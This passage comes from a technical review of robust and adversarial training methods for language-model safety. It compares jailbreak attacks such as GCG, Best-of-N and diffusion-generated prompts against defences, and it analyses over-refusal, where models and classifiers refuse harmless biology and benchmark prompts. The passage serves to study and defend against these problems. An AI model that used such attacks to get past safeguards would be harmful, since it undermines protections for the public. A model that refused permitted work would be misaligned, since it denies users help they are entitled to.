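Here $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The loss is zero when the change in the answers' relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the largest average of these squared errors across the distributions in a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square set.

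Jin and colleagues apply adversarial weighting within answers. Their method, DRTO, splits each answer into segments at points where the model was unsure how to continue, then gives more weight to the segments with the highest loss. In a long piece of reasoning, these may be the few steps where the model goes wrong.

| Method | What the adversary varies | Test | Without robust training | With it |
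|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, reward model | Prompts and their preference labels | RewardBench, choosing the better of two answers | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Mandal and colleagues, DPO | Prompts and their preference labels | MT-Bench, choosing the better of two answers | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| WDPO, 3B model | Preference data | Following precise instructions | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| KLDPO, 3B model | Preference data | Following precise instructions | 0.55 | 0.74 |
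| DRO-REBEL, 1B model | Relative rewards | Preferring the better answer in HH-RLHF | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| DRTO, 8B model | Segments of answers | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 22.4% |

These are ordinary tasks, and none of them involves an attacker trying to get harmful help. Jin and colleagues state that DRTO is meant for natural shifts and lacks formal guarantees against "adversarial or worst-case safety failures". Their tests include grade-school mathematics translated into Spanish, where the score rose from 66.0% to 67.6%. All their results come from a single training run per method, and the gain on MATH-500 is 22 problems out of 500.

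Two of the tests are more relevant to safety. In the safety part of RewardBench, robust training made no difference to the accuracy of Mandal and colleagues' reward model, which went from 81.0% to 80.9%. The other test uses HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model succeeds in that test if training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, so it does not have to write a safe answer of its own.

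The shifts in preferences were also milder than an attack. In one experiment, *Robust LLM Alignment* trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on artificial preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it with preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did worse as the preferences moved away from the training mixture, while WDPO and KLDPO held steady. The researchers chose this shift in advance instead of searching for the preferences that would hurt the model most.

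A larger radius would cover more severe shifts, but it can ruin the model. The table shows the effect on Mandal and colleagues' reward model.

| Total variation radius | RewardBench average | Safety part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 48.2% |

Random guessing would give about 50%. At a radius of 1, the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the batch, so each update depends only on the example with the highest loss. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the breadth of the set. Labeling errors could add to the decline, because a mislabeled comparison tends to have a high loss, and the model then learns from the error.

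Their robust DPO did not collapse in this way, and its accuracy on data like the training data rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius increased. Protecting against shifts would not normally improve accuracy on the original distribution, so part of the benefit may come from concentrating on difficult examples.

Robust training can also need more data. The proof for WDPO and KLDPO implies that the error in the learned weights shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error would then take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. The DRO-REBEL paper proves the faster rate for Wasserstein and KL sets, so robustness does not inherently require the slower rate. Both proofs assume a simplified model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features.

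Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, do use safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. Their adversary leaves the data alone and makes small changes $\epsilon$ to the model's weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon_S\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon_S)$$

The subscript $S$ restricts the changes to the parts of the network most closely linked to safety. In the researchers' analysis, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the increase in the worst-case loss. They report that the method improved safety across the benchmarks, and more so when combined with protection against bad data. A robust constraint over prompts would still need its own evidence, because stability under small weight changes does not limit what an attacker can achieve by changing the prompt.

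### Giving each prompt its own worst version

Reweighting can make a prompt more common but cannot change its text. Adversarial training lets the adversary alter every prompt by up to a distance $b$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b}\ell_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

This is also a form of distributionally robust optimization. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that results from moving each prompt by at most $b$, whereas the usual Wasserstein set limits only the average movement.

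For language models, the inner maximum is hard to find because text changes in discrete steps. An algorithm such as GCG has to try many replacements for individual word fragments, and repeating this for every training example takes a lot of compute. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search. A language model first converts each word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The adversary adds $\delta$ to these numbers and uses the gradient of the loss to find changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the altered numbers need not correspond to any real text.

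Hu and colleagues credit Xhonneux and colleagues with introducing an efficient version in 2024, which needs orders of magnitude less computation than training with discrete searches. In the form that Hu and colleagues use, the adversarial loss is

$$\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\,|\,x+\delta)$$

where $y$ is a harmful answer and $y_{\text{refusal}}$ a refusal. The adversary changes $\delta$ to raise the loss, and training changes $\theta$ to lower it. A second term penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations, since otherwise it could learn to refuse everything.

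Hu and colleagues set the distance limit to infinity and restricted only the number of search steps. The training therefore covers whatever the search reaches, and the developer has no stated set of prompts over which to claim that a constraint holds.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

The continuous search starts from the prompts in the training set. If that set contains no requests in the past tense, for example, changing the embeddings of present-tense requests may not prepare the model for them. Hu and colleagues call this the distribution gap, and try to close it by generating more varied prompts. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), has four steps:

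1. Take a harmful answer from HarmBench's training set.
2. Have a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts that could have led to this answer.
3. Try the prompts on the model that is to be trained, and keep the 16 that work best.
4. Apply continuous adversarial training to the prompts collected in this way, 1,600 in total.

Most language models write from left to right, so they are not good at finding a prompt that leads to a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, including the prompt before a fixed answer.

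The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. A request counted as broken by "any attack" if at least one of five methods succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless prompts that sound harmful, and MMLU tests general knowledge. The results for Llama3-8B were as follows.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered | MMLU |
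|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| MixAT (discrete and continuous attacks) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

DAT needs both of its parts. Continuous training alone stopped Best-of-N but not diffusion prompts, and training on diffusion prompts alone did the reverse. Combining them reduced the share of requests that at least one attack could break to 36%, less than half the share for MixAT, the best earlier method.

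On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered this share to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for continuous training. But the DAT version answered only 46.4% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 54.4% after continuous training and 74.8% before any adversarial training. Part of its advantage over continuous training may therefore come from refusing more. In tests on Llama3-8B with a range of settings, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than the earlier methods at similar levels of compliance.

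The comparison still favours DAT because it had trained on diffusion prompts, though for different requests, and these were by far the most successful attack on the other hardened models. The five attacks also do not include past-tense rewording or translation, the examples Hu and colleagues use to explain the problem.

Raising the number of diffusion prompts used in training from 1 to 16 per harmful behaviour reduced the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%. Compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%, so the improvement did not come from the model refusing more often.

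### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. Let $q(x|y)$ be the distribution of prompts that naturally precede a harmful answer $y$, and $p_{\text{diff}}(x|y)$ the distribution from which the diffusion model draws. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ and $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case losses under the two, where the worst case is over the perturbations $\delta$. If that loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and if

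$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot|y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot|y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Suppose both averages use the same harmful answers, and for a given answer $y$ the two prompt distributions differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon_y$. Moving this much probability can at most replace losses of $-M$ with losses of $M$, which changes the average for that answer by $2M\varepsilon_y$. Averaging over the answers gives the result.

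The difficulty lies in $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows the natural distribution $q$, so nobody can measure how far the diffusion model is from it. Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so $M=1$. For the theorem to guarantee that the two failure rates differ by at most 1 in 100,000, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 1 in 200,000. Because total variation ignores similarity between texts, even a good diffusion model could have a large $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $2M$, which holds for any two distributions and so gives no information.

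The value of $M$ is also a problem. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded but does not provide a bound. The training loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which can grow arbitrarily large in magnitude as a probability approaches zero.

The training prompts also do not follow $p_{\text{diff}}$, because the researchers keep only the best 16 of every 1,000. The total variation distance between equal weights on those 16 and equal weights on all 1,000 is 0.984. At equal levels of compliance, a model trained on the 16 best prompts resisted 78% of the diffusion attacks, while one trained on the 16 worst resisted 39%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the training data must represent the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers. The result also fits the simpler explanation that effective attacks make better training examples, however natural they are.

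Even a perfect diffusion model, with $\varepsilon=0$, would only make the two averages equal. The theorem does not ensure that either is low. $R_{\text{pop}}$ also weights prompts by how often they occur in natural language rather than how often an attacker would send them.

### A constraint or a better average

Distributionally robust optimization can in principle enforce a constraint. Since every $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound, a model with cost $c$ satisfies the robust constraint over a KL set if there is some $\lambda>0$ for which

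$$\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[\,e^{c/\lambda}\,]\le d$$

A developer could replace the average cost in *Safe RLHF* with this expression and adjust $\lambda$ during training, along with the weight on the harm penalty. The robust methods described above instead minimise a worst-case training loss, without a limit on harm.

Rare failures would make even the constrained version hard to train. If 1 answer in 100,000 is unsafe, about one in 1,600 batches of 64 prompts contains a failure. If unsafe answers score 1 and safe answers score 0, the adversary has nothing to reweight in the other batches.

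The developer can add many difficult prompts to make failures more frequent. The new mixture then becomes the reference distribution, and the radius measures distance from that mixture instead of from ordinary use. A lower loss on the mixture is good evidence that the model has improved on difficult prompts. To claim that the model meets a limit, the developer still has to test it on separate data from a stated distribution and calculate a bound for the chosen ambiguity set.

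Adversarial training is stricter about each prompt because the adversary looks for the worst version of it. However, training averages the results over prompts, so good results on some can offset failures on others. The search is also approximate, so a longer search or a different attack may find a harmful answer that a few gradient steps missed. After DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36 of the 100 test requests to Llama3-8B, so that model does not meet any strict per-prompt constraint.

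As language-model researchers have used them so far, both approaches improve average performance on harder data. This may make the model more difficult to attack, but the developer cannot cite the training objective as a safety guarantee.

### Attacks outside the training set

How much adversarial training helps against new attacks depends on how closely they resemble the ones used in training. *CHASE* (2026) criticises earlier work for mostly training and testing on the same family of attacks. This criticism is too harsh on continuous training, which reduced the success rate of GCG from 39% to 4% in Hu and colleagues' tests without training on any GCG strings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also tests continuous training against six attacks, four that add strings to a prompt and two that work with whole prompts.

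*CHASE* uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests without templates. Training a second model against this attacker protected it against a broader range of attacks than training on fixed templates did. The paper attributes this to the attacker rediscovering framings that many known jailbreaks share. If so, a jailbreak that uses none of these framings could still work. The defended model also became more cautious with harmless fiction and role-play.

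*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports especially good transfer for a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text. After training on three kinds of harmful prompts (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings), the defence rejected 96.6% of attacks on average. Training on plain requests alone lowered this only to 96.4%, so the defence had evidently learned something more general than the wording of particular jailbreaks.

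The remaining 3.6% matters against attackers who keep trying, and an average over several attack families can hide one that succeeds much more often. In Hu and colleagues' tests of Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, Best-of-N on 56% and diffusion prompts on 92%.

A developer who had tested that model only with GCG would have thought it well protected. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra similarly withstood the known cyber jailbreaks but not some new ones.

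## What does worst-case caution cost in refusals and usefulness?

A model that refuses every request meets any limit on harmful answers, but it is useless. Stricter safety requirements tend to make models refuse more often. For example, Hu and colleagues' adversarial training made Llama3-8B refuse more harmless requests.

### Fewer permitted models

Let $\Pi_\rho$ be the set of models that satisfy a robust constraint with radius $\rho$:

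$$\Pi_\rho=\Big\{\pi:\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\,c(x,y)\,]\le d\Big\}$$

A larger radius requires the model to stay within the limit under more distributions, which can only shrink the set of permitted models. If $\rho_1\le\rho_2$, then $\Pi_{\rho_2}\subseteq\Pi_{\rho_1}$. The usefulness of the best permitted model therefore falls or stays the same as the radius grows. A model that always refuses is permitted at every radius, as long as refusals count as zero toward the limit and $d$ is not negative.

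How quickly the other models fail the constraint depends on the prompts. Telling someone how long to boil an egg is safe whoever asks, so a shift towards such questions never forces a refusal. The constraint reduces usefulness on prompts where any useful answer might do harm, and on prompts where the cost model scores harmless answers as harmful. The worst distribution in the set concentrates on these prompts. If every useful answer carries a risk above the limit under some distribution in the set, only models that refuse nearly everything meet the constraint. CS-RLHF keeps to average costs because its designers expect a worst-case condition to make training brittle.

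### One question from a hundred people

Suppose 100 people ask a model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Ninety-nine want to clean a bathroom safely, and one wants to hurt somebody. They all use the same words, so the model cannot tell them apart, and its refusal policy is a single number $a$, the probability that it answers.

Let the cost be 1 when the model helps the attacker and 0 otherwise, with a limit of $d=0.02$. The cost now depends on who is asking, so the distribution has to cover senders as well as prompts. If $\theta$ is the attackers' share of the senders, the expected constraint is

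$$\theta a\le d$$

With $\theta=0.01$, the constraint holds even at $a=1$, and the model can answer everyone. A robust constraint uses the highest share in the ambiguity set, $\theta_{\max}$, so the most helpful permitted policy is

$$a=\min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{\theta_{\max}}\right)$$

| Permitted shift | Highest attacker share | Requests answered | Harmless users refused, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
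| None (expected constraint) | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Attackers up to 2 times as common | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| Attackers up to 10 times as common | 10% | 20% | 79 |
| Total variation of 0.25 | 26% | 7.7% | 91 |
| Any distribution | 100% | 2% | 97 |

Refusing at random is also a poor defence. At $a=0.02$, an attacker who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting an answer, while a harmless user will probably give up after one or two refusals. If the model must either always answer this question or always refuse it, the robust constraint allows it to answer only if $\theta_{\max}$ is at most 2%.

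If one sender in 100 is an attacker, a model that refuses them all turns away 99 harmless users for each attack it prevents. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a harmless user and does damage $H$ when given to an attacker. Refusing is then worthwhile only if $H$ is above 99, or above 9 if attackers make up 10% of senders. For cleaning products, $H$ is probably low, because the bottles carry much the same information as a warning. For a nerve agent, $H$ could be in the millions, and a developer might reasonably refuse thousands of chemists to stop one attacker.

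### Smaller and more structured sets

One remedy is to choose a smaller set. If the developer had good evidence that attackers never make up more than 2% of the people who ask this question, the robust constraint would not add refusals or reduce usefulness. As the chat logs showed, however, such shares are hard to measure and can change from one model to the next.

A developer can also use what it knows about its users. Suppose 80 of the 99 harmless users have verified accounts, and the developer assumes that no attacker has one. The model can then answer all 80. Among the other 20 senders, the attacker's share is 5%, and a tenfold increase takes it to 50%. If the same limit applies within this group, the model may answer 4% of the group's requests, so it refuses about 18 harmless users instead of 79.

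This benefit depends on the assumption about verified accounts. McPhillips (2026) reports in the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. The company described five of them in detail, including work on bird flu and on a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The people involved were "working scientists", who would presumably pass many credential checks. They had also evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm.

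### Regret instead of loss

Another remedy is to have the adversary maximise a policy's regret instead of its loss. Regret is the gap between the policy's result and the best result any policy could have had in the same circumstances. Minimising worst-case regret therefore counts a needless refusal as a mistake, unlike minimising worst-case loss.

In the cleaning example, let $H=20$ and suppose the attackers' share lies somewhere between 1% and 10%. The average value of answering is $(1-\theta)-20\theta$, which is 0.79 at a share of 1% and −1.1 at a share of 10%. Refusing has a value of zero. A developer who looks only at the worst case refuses everyone, because answering might have a value of −1.1. But refusing everyone has a regret of 0.79 if the share turns out to be 1%. The two possible regrets are equal when

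$$0.79\,(1-a)=1.1\,a$$

which gives $a\approx 0.42$ and a worst-case regret of 0.46. The regret-based policy answers 42% of requests, where the worst-case policy answers none. It also breaks the earlier safety limit, since at an attacker share of 10% its expected cost is 0.042. Minimising regret trades harm against usefulness and does not enforce a ceiling on harm.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to errors in the reward model. Let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward for answer $i$ to some prompt and $\pi_i$ the probability that the language model gives that answer. The true rewards may differ from the learned ones by a total of $\delta$ across all the answers. Ordinary DRO then solves

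$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

because the adversary does most damage by subtracting $\delta$ from the reward of the likeliest answer. The model protects itself by spreading its probability, and the penalty takes no account of which answers have the higher rewards. The regret version, DRRO, solves

$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Here the adversary adds $\delta$ to the reward of an answer that already scores well but the model rarely gives, to increase the model's regret.

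Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and let $\delta=2$. DRO gives the first two answers 50% each, for an average learned reward of 2.5. DRRO gives them 75% and 25%, for an average of 2.75. Under DRRO's "water-filling" rule, each answer above a threshold $t$, here 1.5, gets a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$, except the best answer, which gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more answers receive some probability, until the model chooses almost evenly among all of them. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank the answers correctly, DRRO's true average reward is at least as high as DRO's.

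A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training algorithm approximates the rule with a bonus calculated from sampled answers. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, results were measured with a second reward model not used in training. The best improvement over the starting model was 1.43 for DRRO, 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods, and 0.79 for DRO. A simpler version of DRRO reached 1.17, above DRO but below both standard methods, so DRRO's advantage over the standard methods depends on design details.

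These results support the complaint that worst-case training can be needlessly pessimistic. They provide little evidence about attackers, because the uncertainty is in the rewards and the prompt distribution stays fixed. Hedging by giving the second-best answer a quarter of the time is harmless if both answers are decent essays, but it could be dangerous if one explains how to culture a pathogen.

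### A guarantee that mostly withholds answers

Few experiments impose a real worst-case guarantee and count how often the system then does nothing. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) did this with models that answer specialist questions, such as medical exam questions. An automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers among those released must stay within a set limit at every moment, not only in the long run.

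Their method, CSA, keeps a running score for each of 15 confidence thresholds. The score starts at 1 and changes with every answer that the threshold would let through:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,(1-\lambda X_t),\qquad X_t=\begin{cases}1-\alpha&\text{if the answer is wrong}\\-\alpha&\text{if it is right}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error budget and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. With a budget of 5%, one wrong answer cancels the effect of about 19 right ones on a threshold's score. CSA uses a threshold only after that score passes a high preset level, which would rarely happen if the threshold were unsafe. Until a threshold passes that level, CSA withholds every answer.

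On eight collections of questions in their ordinary order, CSA stayed within the budget in every trial and released 53% of answers on average. The researchers then rearranged the questions in adversarial orders, in 16 settings with ten trials each. CSA was the only one of ten methods without a violation, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that CSA achieves "non-refusing deployment on every cell". A method called NEX-Conf released answers in all 16 settings but exceeded the budget in 12.

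The adversary here only reordered a fixed set of questions, a much weaker attack than writing new ones. Even so, in more than half the settings, CSA kept its guarantee by answering no questions. A hospital that needs answers would have to loosen the budget, improve the model or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Most measurements of over-refusal concern safety training in general, not a formal worst-case constraint. The first dedicated benchmark was XSTest (2023). According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), 200 of its 450 prompts are unsafe and 250 are safe but often sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Only the safe prompts count towards the over-refusal rate. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OR-Bench's tests of 32 models,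 the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six recent models in August 2026 on XSTest, the hardest 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, and a newer collection called FalseReject. It counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models agreed. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it distinguished the model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier, a separate program that stops a request before or during the answer.

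| Refusals of harmless prompts | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by the classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

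XSTest is now too easy to tell these models apart, but the two harder benchmarks still show large differences. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5's total is 23.6% when blocks are included, which is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Opus 5 looks like the least restrictive model when blocks are left out.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) also finds that models with higher safety scores tend to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Its over-refusal scores were fairly consistent with OR-Bench's but not with XSTest's. On average, models needlessly refused 16% of questions about hate and discrimination, the highest rate for any topic, but only 3% of questions that touched on illegal activities.

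A correlation between models does not determine how much usefulness any one of them must give up for safety. In Jordan's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 97.4% of the harmful requests in a collection called StrongREJECT, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9%. Flash nearly matched Pro on these requests while its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard was 12 points lower, although the 5% of harmful requests it did not refuse might matter a great deal to an attacker.

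Weidener and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, involving a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Across 19 models in May 2026, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To measure judgement separately from caution, the researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless version from its rate on the riskiest one. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 0.79, although six other models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It showed no improvement on the riskiest prompts, so the drop came mainly from refusing more harmless work.

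The measure counts every refusal of the riskiest version as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since three of the most permissive models refused only 1 of 75 attempts to get help with plainly harmful biology. Half of the 18 leading models often gave partial answers to the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. In the cleaning example, a partial answer could list the products to keep apart but leave out the quantities. This would help the 99 harmless users and tell the attacker little.

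The risk of refusal also accumulates when a model carries out a long task by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of automated protein design stops the whole process. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, only 36% of runs would finish.

### Lost ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss for several training methods. The table shows some of the results for Llama3-8B. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

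| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.4% | 27.6% | 96.2% | 7.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 51.7% | 13.2% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| DPO on safety labels | 62.6% | 22.9% | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| NSPO | 76.4% | 27.1% | 93.2% | 0.2% |

*Safe RLHF* lowered the model's GSM8K score by almost 24 points, but the model also gave far more harmful answers than before, so this was not a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The training probably suited this model badly because its developer had already given it safety training. DPO on safety labels is a clearer trade-off, since it slightly reduced harmful answers and lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points.

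The researchers' own method, NSPO, restricts the changes that training can make to the model's weights. Let $W$ be a matrix of weights and let the columns of $K$ record the model's internal activity on 1,000 samples of ordinary work. Training may add a change $\Delta$ only if $\Delta K=0$, so that

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the matrix treats the ordinary samples as before. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and it covers only activity that resembles the samples. Most losses were within one percentage point, and the largest in the table is 2.9 points. A large loss of ability is therefore avoidable, at least for small models and ordinary safety data. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal, so a model could do well on all of them and still turn away many harmless users.

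### The overhead of separate classifiers

A developer can leave the model's weights alone and put the caution into a separate classifier. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models generate from its written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

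*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successor, which works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The paper compares this design with three others.

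| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The new system saves a lot of compute. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%. Refusals fell less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

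The evidence for better protection is also weaker than it appears in the table. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no stronger than the previous generation, they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none.

In the running example of one million prompts a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals. Even if these included all 100 attackers' prompts, four out of five refused prompts would come from other people. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, 37 out of 38 would.

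Like a failure rate, a refusal rate is an average over typical prompts, so it can hide a much higher rate among a small group of them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns laboratory biology, and half of all refusals fall on those prompts. If the overall refusal rate is 0.05%, a quarter of the biology prompts are refused. Cunningham and colleagues don't give this breakdown, but they found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did.

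### Biologists and the case for narrow safeguards

Biologists have complained about such refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude once refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about k-mers (short stretches of genetic sequence) the same week it freely discussed dangerous viruses.

In September 2026, the researcher and a colleague asked several models about a method for finding microbes in patients' samples. The method uses a soap-like plant compound to break open human cells so that an enzyme can remove the human DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and all the models with downloadable weights answered. The colleague, an expert in the technique, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the answers from two of the downloadable models at 85%, including one that cost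 five cents.

This example covers one question and one judge, but it shows that a refused user can switch to a downloadable model. A biologist who does so loses little, and the developer of the stricter model can no longer see what that person is doing.

Defenders of strict safeguards reply that developers can now confine them to a few dangerous subjects, so most people never notice them. The evidence supports this for ordinary users. Recent models refuse hardly any XSTest prompts, and Anthropic's newer classifiers would stop about one request in 2,000. Developers can also correct a classifier that is too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. If few of the newly allowed requests were dangerous, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

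The reply is much less convincing for specialists. Anthropic kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology, where harmless and harmful work look most alike, and Opus 5.5 refused a routine laboratory question a month after the company relaxed the rules for Fable 5. Jordan recorded Opus 5's refusals across 7,664 test prompts. Half came from the classifier, and 517 of the classifier's 794 blocks were on prompts labelled harmless in the benchmarks. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so typical users would not see this rate. But a virologist's ordinary questions may be closer to those prompts than to the traffic behind the one-in-2,000 figure.

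## Can any guarantee cover every possible prompt?

A program that only chooses among 1,000 answers that people have checked in advance is safe under every prompt. Safety is harder to guarantee for a model that writes its own answers to open-ended requests. Two theoretical papers argue that such a model can always be jailbroken, but both rest on assumptions that a real system may not meet. Other researchers have proved guarantees, but each either covers only a restricted set of prompts or bounds something weaker than the chance of a harmful answer.

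### Amplifying a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the text that a model can write as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be tiny, but a prompt $s$ changes it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt are

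$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ therefore moves the model towards $P_-$, much as a page of insults makes further insults likely to follow.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after every prompt, so that on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) its average score never rises above some $\gamma<0$. The components must also remain distinguishable. When $P_-$ writes a text, each new sentence must raise the logarithm of the odds by more than some $\beta>0$ on average, however long the text already is. Then for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt of

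$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

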